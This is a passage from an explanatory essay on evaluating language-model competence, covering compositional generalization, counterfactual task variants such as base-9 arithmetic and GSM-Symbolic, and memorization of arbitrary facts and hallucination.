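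Human mental arithmetic is the closest comparison. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, and may reject 94 as an answer because its last digit is wrong. For 36 + 64, they may notice that the 6 and the 4 make 10. We still say such people can add, even though they use different tricks for different sums. But most can also use column addition when no trick applies, and that procedure works for numbers of any length.

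A model that has to answer in a single token has no such fallback, so its competence is narrower than that of a person with the same score. A model that writes out its steps may have one if it carries them out correctly. There is therefore a strong case that Llama3-8B has a competence for adding and subtracting the numbers on which researchers tested it, and a weaker case for multiplication, where it got only 84% right. Its score on those numbers is poor evidence of how well it would handle longer ones, which it has to read as several tokens.

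## What does success on new combinations and longer inputs show?

A model that adds three-digit numbers well may still fail on ten-digit ones. If it trained only on short numbers, the long ones are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. New combinations of familiar parts can be out of distribution too. Testing a network on both kinds of input helps distinguish a general procedure, which should handle them, from reliance on stored examples, which should fail. However, networks sometimes pass such tests without a general procedure, and sometimes fail them because the training data did not determine the right answer.

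### From "John loves Mary" to "jump twice"

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity, and used it to criticise neural networks as models of the mind. Language learned from a phrasebook isn't systematic, since a tourist can learn to say "The train is late" in Finnish and not know how to say "The bus is late".

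As Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that the two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same thing to both. They concluded that the mind represents thoughts as structures built from parts and has operations that depend on the structure. They allowed for exceptions such as idioms, but thought a system without such structure was very unlikely to show human-like systematicity.

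Later researchers turned the idea into a test by training networks on some combinations of known parts and testing them on others. The best-known version is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced in *Generalization without systematicity*. It consists of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. In one test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, translated as JUMP, while other verbs also appeared in longer commands, such as "run twice", which becomes RUN RUN. The network then had to translate "jump twice". Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, point out that this should be easy for a system that has learned the rule that "X twice" means X and X.

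*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the networks of 2018 were almost perfect on a random sample of test commands, but did very poorly on the jump commands and on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) gives average accuracies of 100% for random test commands and 12.5% for a test that required systematic rules.

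In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had removed much of the problem by training a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the same words had different meanings from task to task. Memorizing a meaning didn't help, so the network had to infer meanings from a few examples. It then translated almost all the jump commands correctly, but it still failed when the output had to be longer than in training. The 2018 failures were therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks, and a network could learn to handle new combinations systematically without being able to handle greater length.

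### Passing without the rule

How much a network's success shows depends on how new the combinations are. In 1994, the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity. A weakly systematic system can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. For example, after training on "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John", it can handle "Mary loves John". An intermediate level covers clauses inside other clauses, as long as their patterns are familiar. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions they never occupied in training.

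A random selection of SCAN commands probably tests only weak systematicity. Vegner and colleagues note that even when the training data left out 98% of the commands, test commands without a conjunction still appeared in training about eight times on average. The jump test is meant to measure strong systematicity, but Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that it does not always do so. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover commands from actions, models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task. Dessì and Baroni's networks handled new combinations better than earlier ones, but their mistakes were unsystematic, which would be odd if they had mastered the rule for "twice".

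Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a less obvious way for a network to pass a test of new combinations. They trained small transformers to apply several functions in sequence to a string of letters. Suppose the training data include "sort the letters, then find the most common one" and the test includes "find the most common letter, then sort". Both give the same answer for every word (*a* for "banana"), so a network can pass by reusing a task it learned in training, without combining anything.

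To see how much this mattered, the researchers used six random lookup tables as functions, so that no two sequences had the same overall effect. Models that had to give the answer directly got 0% of new sequences right, even sequences of only two functions. With more ordinary functions, such as sorting, accuracy was close to zero when no test sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence, and at least 70% when every test sequence did. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose counting a combination as unseen only if its overall effect is new. Models that wrote out the result of each function did much better, and were almost perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, even with the lookup tables.

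### Why comparison generalized and composition did not

A network can generalize further on one task than on another that looks equally hard. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied composition and comparison in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. In composition, the answer to one question is the subject of the next. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Comparison uses two independent facts, such as two people's ages, to work out who is younger.

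To test composition, the researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each. The training data included all 40,000 facts, along with many of the two-step conclusions that follow from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single statements. The network, an eight-layer transformer, had to complete each conclusion without writing any steps.

The model reached 99% accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it could complete at most 9.2% of the unseen conclusions that follow from 95% of the facts. After about 50 times as much training, it could complete nearly all of them. The speed of this delayed generalization, called grokking, depended on the number of conclusions per fact, not on the amount of data. The general circuit's efficiency can explain this, since it needs at most two copies of each fact, however many conclusions follow from it. But accuracy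 on conclusions from the other 5% of facts, which had been set aside, was still zero after 2 million steps.

The network also grokked the comparison task, and this time it succeeded even with facts that it had seen only as single statements. In a harder version, the training data gave no values for some entities, only some of the comparisons between them and others. The network compared these entities with one another correctly 99.3% of the time, versus 33.3% for guessing.

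Activation patching showed the reason for the difference. In composition, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and by layer 5 the network represents Michelle. The upper layers then look up when Michelle was born. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact, and they learn it only if the fact was the second step in some training example. The facts set aside were never used that way in training. On questions about them, the network still represented the right person and relation at layer 5, but the upper layers had no copy of the fact to retrieve.

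On comparison questions, the lower layers look up both facts in parallel, so the network needs only one copy of each and handles the facts set aside like any others. If this account is right, letting layers share weights should help with composition. When Wang and colleagues tried this, generalization to the facts set aside improved, which makes the explanation much more convincing than a circuit diagram alone would.

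### Multiplication and length

Long multiplication repeatedly combines the same few operations, so it tests new combinations and greater length at once. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented each problem as a graph of steps, with larger graphs for longer numbers. To multiply 49 by 7, one multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, then multiplies 4 by 7 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343.

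At the time of testing, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. Training it far beyond that point cost $50,000 and produced no grokking.

Dziri and colleagues attributed the models' successes partly to subgraph matching, in which the models match parts of each graph to parts that appeared in training. For example, training on 29 × 7 would help with 49 × 7, because both involve turning 9 × 7 into 63 and carrying the 6. The models also learned shortcuts, such as that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which let them get part of an answer right without doing the whole calculation.

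Reusing familiar steps is not a sign of incompetence, since ordinary long multiplication also reuses them. The models' inability to combine familiar steps into a larger calculation is better evidence against a general procedure. But a model that has the right procedure and carries it out unreliably could also produce some of these failures. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step calculation comes out right only about 37% of the time.

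That calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Today's reasoning models write out much more of their working and can go back over it, so scores from 2023 don't show how accurate they are. If such a model gets a long product right, we would naturally credit a competence that includes writing and reading the steps, rather than an ability to multiply in one go. We would also have to check that the model had not used a calculator program.

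Models that write out their steps can still have trouble with length. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on sequences with one number of functions and tested them on sequences with another. Models that wrote out each result did well when the two numbers were close, but much less well when they were far apart. The inputs were all equally long, because the researchers had padded them with a function that does nothing. But the frequency of each function in each position changed, and accuracy fell steadily as those frequencies moved away from the ones in training. Some failures of length generalization may therefore have more to do with functions appearing in unfamiliar positions than with the number of steps.

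### When composition succeeds

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, then tested ordinary networks on combinations left out of training. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the networks succeeded almost completely, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can cover every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they did not prove that training will find such a network.

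In their main experiments, the modules combine by addition, so a network can process them in parallel. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, each function works on the output of the previous one. This difference may explain why direct answers generalized in only one of the two cases. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' contrast between comparison and composition, although the experiments differ in many other ways. Written steps can help because they turn a chain of operations into separate, familiar ones. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to determine whether a selected seven of fifteen bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. After training with written steps on about 122 selections, it was more than 95% accurate on the roughly 6,400 others.

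The variety of the training data can matter more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found this for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found it for language in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. In the language task, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. During training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they appear as subjects, as in "The cake on the plate burned".

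Their transformers got only 1.7% of the test sentences right, even with 60% more training data of the original kind. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase, such as plurals and phrases with adjectives or relative clauses, as both subjects and objects. Accuracy rose to about 69%. Adding new verb tenses made little difference, as they had predicted, because tenses don't add to the variety of noun phrases. Adding two invented kinds of noun phrase brought accuracy to 92.4%. Apparently, the more kinds of noun phrase a network has been trained on in both roles, the more readily it treats a further kind the same way. In 120 variants of SCAN, similar gains appeared for new verbs and for new phrase structures, although earlier researchers had thought new structures were inherently harder for transformers.

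### When is failure no fault?

Training data sometimes don't determine the answer to a test question. Someone who knows only that Ann is taller than Bob and that Cat is taller than Dan cannot work out whether Ann is taller than Cat. Redhardt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one group of modules never appears with another in training. Several rules can then fit the training data perfectly but give different results when the groups are combined. Their networks generalized poorly in this case. If a network did give the tester's answer, that would be weak evidence of competence, because the training data supported other answers equally well.

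It is harder to say whether the test with "the cake on the plate" is fair. Moisio and colleagues discuss a standard that Atticus Geiger and co-authors proposed in 2019. Roughly, a test is fair if a learner could pass it by memorizing, from the training data alone, how each operation treats each form of input. A fair test may include new words, but it may not put a form of phrase in a role where the learner has never seen it. The test with "the cake on the plate" is unfair by this standard, and other researchers have called it ill-posed.

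Moisio and colleagues reply that the standard is too strict, since people routinely understand long subjects with a structure they have never met. Their own result supports this. Even with the added variety, the training data contained no long subjects with the tested structure, so the test was still unfair by Geiger's standard, yet the networks nearly always passed. A test that meets the standard is fair, but a network's failure on a test that doesn't meet it can still be evidence that the network lacks the competence.

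The training data for Wang and colleagues' composition network contained every fact it needed and many examples of the rule, and a network trained under similar conditions learned to compare. The composition network failed because of how it stored facts, so its failure does show a limit to its competence.

### What is new to a model trained on the web?

All these tests depend on knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders rarely know this for a large language model. Vegner and colleagues therefore think claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves. Models trained on ordinary text handle "The cake on the plate burned" easily, but their training data certainly included sentences of that form, so this success is not evidence of strong systematicity.

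Finding an unseen item is easy. For example, a randomly chosen pair of ten-digit numbers is almost certainly new. But a model's training text probably included many other ten-digit sums, so success supports only a claim about numbers of that length. Researchers can also recreate the jump test by inventing a verb, explaining it in the prompt and asking the model to use it in longer commands. The verb is certainly new, but the patterns around it may not be, because it is much harder to invent a sentence structure that appears nowhere on the web.

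Pruthi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training Llama3-8B further to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy improved substantially on programs that did the same job as a training program in a different way, but only slightly on programs that did a new job. The researchers could not control every other difference between the programs, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. It does show that a real model's gains on new programs may not extend equally to new tasks.

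### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, but most of these tests measure behaviour, and a system could in principle pass them without having the representations described in that claim. A table of stored replies could respond to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" equally well, but only because whoever filled it in had included both. In a system that builds both thoughts from the same parts, the ability to handle one comes with the ability to handle the other because of how the system works.

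Redhardt and colleagues found signs of such parts in their networks. The networks did better on new combinations when a probe could more accurately read from their activity which modules the current task used. The correlation was weaker in image generators asked for pictures such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. But a network may not use information that a probe can read. Vegner and colleagues, for example, describe a transformer whose activity contained the parts of each task, yet it failed on new combinations until its makers added a component that took those parts as input.

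Wang and colleagues' composition network similarly had the right person and the right relation at layer 5 but still could not answer. It could answer two-step questions about Michelle's birth only if that fact had already been used as a second step in training, a limit unrelated to the subject matter. The test scores showed that the network failed on one group of facts, but explaining why required examining the circuit.

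## What does failure on altered versions of a familiar task show?

Outsiders can rarely check which questions a language model has already seen, but they can change an assumption of the task. For example, they can ask for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. Column addition works in both bases, but base-9 sums are far rarer in ordinary text. Researchers call the altered task a counterfactual variant because it changes one assumption but requires the same underlying procedure.

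Language models often do much worse on altered versions of a familiar task than on the original. These failures show that the ability is narrower than it seemed, but a narrow ability can still be a competence.

### From base 10 to base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 55 and 71, we first add the units, 5 and 1, to get 6. In the next column, 5 and 7 make twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 136. The same steps in base 10 give 126, because twelve is one ten with two left over. A machine that adds column by column would only need to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas a table of base-10 sums would need thousands of new entries.

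In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and playing guitar chords. They tested four language models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally the strongest. A model might fail only because it has not understood the change, so they also asked easier questions as a comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18, for example). The table gives some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

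| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Check on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
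| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually understood how a task had been changed but still did worse on it. In chess it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while in logic it lost only 16 points. Some other models didn't always do worse. Google's PaLM-2, for example, did slightly better with the compass turned round than with the ordinary one.

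These models date from 2023, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. The experiment is still useful for interpreting such a drop.

### Was base 9 simply harder?

An altered task may be inherently harder than the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. But GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, and those take more steps than two-digit sums in base 9. Length therefore explains little of the drop to 38.6% in base 9.

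How common a variant is explains GPT-4's accuracy better than how close it is to the familiar version. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. GPT-4 scored 60.2% and 74.0% in the two common bases and 38.6% and 56.5% in the two rare ones, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best on drop-D, which many guitarists use. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as a memorization-like effect.

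Another of their arguments for memorization is less convincing. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy in base 16 fell from 74.0% to 9.1%, while accuracy in base 10 fell only to 83.4%. They suggest that accuracy in base 10 stayed high because longer sums are no harder for a model that has memorized the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored most of their sums. It probably had instead a fairly reliable method for base 10 that it could not apply to base 16.

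GPT-4 could carry over more than these scores suggest. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to 1,000 test sums, so GPT-4 must have used something more general. The examples may have taught it a method, but with so few of them it seems more likely that they helped it use what it had already learned. A gap remained, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, but a model that only recited base-10 answers would not reach 88.4% in base 9.

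Success on an altered version can mislead too. For example, replacing "dogs" with "headphones" throughout a logic problem can make its premises contradict common sense, but a model that had memorized the original could swap the words back and reuse the old answer. Wu and colleagues think this may be why scores on the logic task stayed high.

### Shuffled alphabets

A similar dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many problems of this and other kinds about as well as people did.

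Damian Hodel and Jevin West answered in *Response* (2023) that the models might have met similar problems in training, so they made up an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r*. In this alphabet, if *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, then *f z t n* should become *f z t j*. In other problems, the changed letter moved two places instead of one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the alphabet with symbols. Both pairs found that GPT models did worse with unfamiliar alphabets than with the usual one.

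The original researchers suspected that the models were failing at counting rather than at analogy. To solve these problems, a model has to work out where each letter stands in the new alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting through lists. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The model wasn't told to use a program, but it often wrote one to find the positions of the letters, and it worked out the analogy itself. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of people, while GPT-4 without the ability to run programs did significantly worse than people.

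This is good evidence that the analogies were not beyond GPT-4, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. The prompt for plain GPT-4 asked for the answer alone, while the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra writing. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. This limits the counting explanation but does not refute it, because a model that can find one neighbour may still make mistakes when a problem needs several.

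Webb and colleagues make the general point that a subject can fail a test because of the test's auxiliary demands, the things it requires besides the ability in question. A child who can't read the instructions, for example, may fail an arithmetic test. If finding letters in a list is an auxiliary demand, failing at it is little evidence about the ability to see analogies. One could reply that recognising the next letter in a sequence is part of seeing the analogy. The reply has some force, but a person who looked up the positions on a numbered chart would still have to see what the two strings had in common.

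### New names and numbers in school problems

The change can be much smaller than a new alphabet. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals, and tested 25 models.

Most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and contamination could explain some of the other drops.

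The variation in scores between sets is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. Its score on 100 questions would vary by luck with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst scores from 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The scores of a pupil who understood the method but made occasional slips would vary in the same way.

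In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all openly available and under 30 billion parameters. They allowed for the fact that some templates are harder than others by fitting the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is the difficulty of the template. If new versions are harder for a model, b is negative. The estimate of b was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

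The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added number size to the equation, the new versions no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models. The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. The drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. For two models, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

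A result that falls short of significance doesn't show that there was no drop, because a real loss of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original questions. But the re-analysis does undermine the claim that the models in general failed for one reason.

*GSM-Symbolic* tested models on math problems with an added remark that makes no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for the worst affected.

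School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the five affects the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to correct that expectation by including in the prompt eight solved problems that contained irrelevant remarks. Llama3-8B did no better, and another model did slightly worse. Examples had helped GPT-4 a great deal in base 9, so their failure to help here makes it harder to attribute the errors to a misunderstanding of the task. These models, too, date from 2024 or earlier.

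### Changed rules and invented facts

More recent experiments have tested models trained to reason. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then replaced a rule in some of the test problems with a false one and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the false rule. For instance, a problem might require addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14.

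The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.80% on ordinary problems and 41.20% on altered ones. The smaller model's score fell from 64.20% to 36.00%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty questions probably explain little of the drop.

Chen and colleagues describe one response in which a model ignored the new order of operations and used the usual one. They overstate the case in calling this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. The same model followed the false rule in 41.20% of cases, where reciting the true rule would have counted as wrong. The comparison also includes only models that had received the training, so it can't show that the training caused the failures. Finally, the altered problems came from only part of the ordinary test. If that part was harder than the rest, the false rules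 did not cause all of the drop.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of an earlier benchmark, CofCa, which compared questions about real facts with a separate set of questions about invented ones. A model might get 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, whether the facts are real or invented. If 80% of the real questions were easy but only half of the invented ones were, the model would score 84% on the real set and 75% on the invented set. The nine-point drop would look like an effect of memory but would come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

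To avoid this, they took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of each passage with invented names, dates and numbers. The new details had to preserve the logic of the passage. If a passage mentioned fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers also had to add up. They could then compare each question about real facts with its invented counterparts.

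All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. The drops were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that required reasoning and had a different answer in the invented version. More reasoning did not remove the gap. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high.

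When the models got one of these reasoning questions wrong in the invented version, their answer matched the real-world one only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so they were not simply reciting the real answers. Familiarity evidently helped in some other way. Perhaps invented names are harder to track because a model may have to process them as several unfamiliar tokens. Still, a model that answers 92.30% of questions about invented facts correctly is mostly using the passage it was given.

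The drops in *MemoReason* are much smaller than those of 2023, but this doesn't show that newer models would do well in base 9, because a new base changes a step in the method of answering, which new names and dates leave unchanged. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that changing a rule could still cause a large drop in 2025, at least in small models.

### The edge of a competence

A model that fails on an altered task may lack a competence, or it may have one that works only under certain conditions, just as a good driver may lose control on ice.

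If researchers had tested the network that adds modulo 113 only by changing the modulus, they might have missed its general procedure and concluded that it had memorized its answers. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's errors in base 9 don't show that it lacked a competence to add in base 10.

The failures in other bases do count against the broader claim that GPT-4 could add in any base it was told to use. Wu and colleagues were mainly addressing this claim. They conclude that the models often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer, but those procedures could still be reliable where they apply. Whether a drop in accuracy counts against a model's competence therefore depends on which competence someone has claimed it has.

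### Conditions drawn around the successes

This defence can excuse any failure if its conditions are chosen to fit the correct answers. Someone who always calls heads is right whenever the coin lands heads, but that doesn't show an ability to predict coin tosses. Similarly, one could claim that GPT-4 adds perfectly in base 9 under special conditions, and then say that those conditions held only for the 38.6% of sums it got right.

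One safeguard is to state the conditions before seeing the results, and to use only conditions that can be checked without them. Anyone can tell whether a sum uses "numbers written in base 10" without knowing how the model did, but nobody can apply the condition "when the coin lands heads" until the outcome is known.

Stating in advance the conditions under which a model succeeds isn't enough to excuse its failures elsewhere. One could state beforehand that it succeeds on questions that were in its training data, but a model that succeeds only there may only have memorized the answers. The conditions should also matter for the task. Ice matters for driving because steering and braking depend on grip, and the base matters for addition because it determines when to carry. The size of five kiwis has no bearing on how many kiwis there are, so its mention in a problem does little to excuse a model's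 failure. Such a failure also casts some doubt on the model's earlier successes. If the model turns every number it reads into an operation, it got the original problem right partly because every number there happened to be needed for the answer.

A condition that is irrelevant to a task can still affect how well a system performs it. Noise has nothing to do with arithmetic, but people calculate badly in a noisy room. Someone defending a network may similarly blame its failure on awkward notation or a long list of letters. This defense is legitimate if there is independent evidence that the condition hinders the network, which Webb and colleagues sought when they let GPT-4 use programs. Without such evidence, saying that the conditions were wrong only restates that the network failed.

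The pattern of failures is also evidence of what the model has learned. If accuracy falls gradually as problems get longer or more complicated, the model may have a general method that it carries out imperfectly. If accuracy instead depends on how common the material is, as it did across the four altered bases, the model has probably learned separate, partial methods for different versions of the task. Neither pattern is decisive. The modular network fails abruptly when the modulus changes, but changing the modulus changes the task, so the failure doesn't count against the network's competence. And people with a real ability are still better at what they have practised, as when a pianist plays more fluently in C major than in F sharp major.

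By these tests, GPT-4's failures in base 9 do not undermine the case that it has a base-10 competence. Its ability to judge chess openings looks more doubtful. Someone who knows how each piece moves should manage when two kinds of piece swap places, and GPT-4 could identify where the pieces stood. Its near-chance score suggests that it relied heavily on familiar openings, although the usual starting position is a condition one can state beforehand and does affect which moves are legal. The models in *MemoReason* lost only a few points when every name and date was new, so there is little failure to explain.

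### Do people do any better?

If people also failed the altered versions, a model's failure on them would hardly show that it lacks an ordinary competence. On the shuffled-alphabet problems, people did better than plain GPT-4, but their accuracy still fell significantly when letters moved two places instead of one. That drop is not good evidence that they had only memorized the easier problems.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse on unfamiliar versions when short of time, but not necessarily when they can think and revise. This is plausible for arithmetic in base 9. Most adults would make mistakes if they had to answer at once, because they are used to carrying at ten. With a pencil and a reminder of the rule, many could correct themselves.

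A fair comparison would therefore give models the same help as people. Wu and colleagues wondered whether their tests gave models enough room to work through the problems, and GPT-4 did better after 16 examples, which suggests that the first test did not show all it could do. If we say that a person who needs a reminder and a pencil can add in base 9, we should accept that GPT-4 could too, though less reliably than in base 10.

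## Can recalling a memorized fact manifest a competence?

Someone can correct a mistake in base-9 arithmetic by thinking about the rule, but they can't correct a wrong date for Marie Curie's birthday that way, because 7 November does not follow from her name, her discoveries or anyone else's birthday. A language model that gives the right date without looking it up must have stored it during training or guessed it, and a random guess would be right about once in 365 attempts.

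Evidence that a model has memorized sums counts against its having a competence to add. But a model can only be competent at giving birthdays if it has memorized them, so memorizing them is not a flaw. Whether a correct birthday manifests a competence depends on how the model stores and retrieves the date.

### Facts that no rule supplies

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts of this kind arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, such as the results of calculations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that a learner has to observe arbitrary facts, whereas systematic facts follow from underlying rules. Some facts lie in between. Curie's original surname, Skłodowska, makes a Polish birthplace likely, so a model could answer "Warsaw" by association without having memorized where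 she was born.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a system has memorized one training example as

M = P(correct after training on everything) − P(correct after training on everything else).

If a birthday appears in a single obituary, the first probability may be close to 1 and the second about 1/365, so M is close to 1. For 55 + 71, which is in the modular network's training data, M would be close to 0, because the finished network would almost certainly get the sum right even if it had been trained without it.

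Feldman then argues that a learner often has to memorize rare examples to be accurate. Suppose a collection of n bird photographs contains only one picture of a certain species. The species might make up about 1/n of all bird photographs, in which case it will probably turn up again, or it might be so rare that it never will. The learner can't tell which from one picture. A learner that ignores all such pictures loses no accuracy on the very rare species but does badly on the others, so the best policy is to memorize them all.

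The loss in accuracy can be large. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of item, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. Feldman assumes that the learner can't predict the labels of these examples from the other examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to typical datasets, but the assumption is plainly true for birthdays.

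### Facts seen once and facts never seen

A model can only store the facts in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often it will face questions about facts that aren't there. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone no other statement mentions. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't mention that person. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

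A model that always names a date will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match the actual frequencies. Here s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ.

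The model may still recall every birthday that it saw once. The errors mostly concern people it never saw, and the number of people mentioned once is used only to estimate how many of those there are. A model could also avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", but then δ would be large. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, so the theorem predicts errors for models that have had only this first stage of training, though later training can change that.

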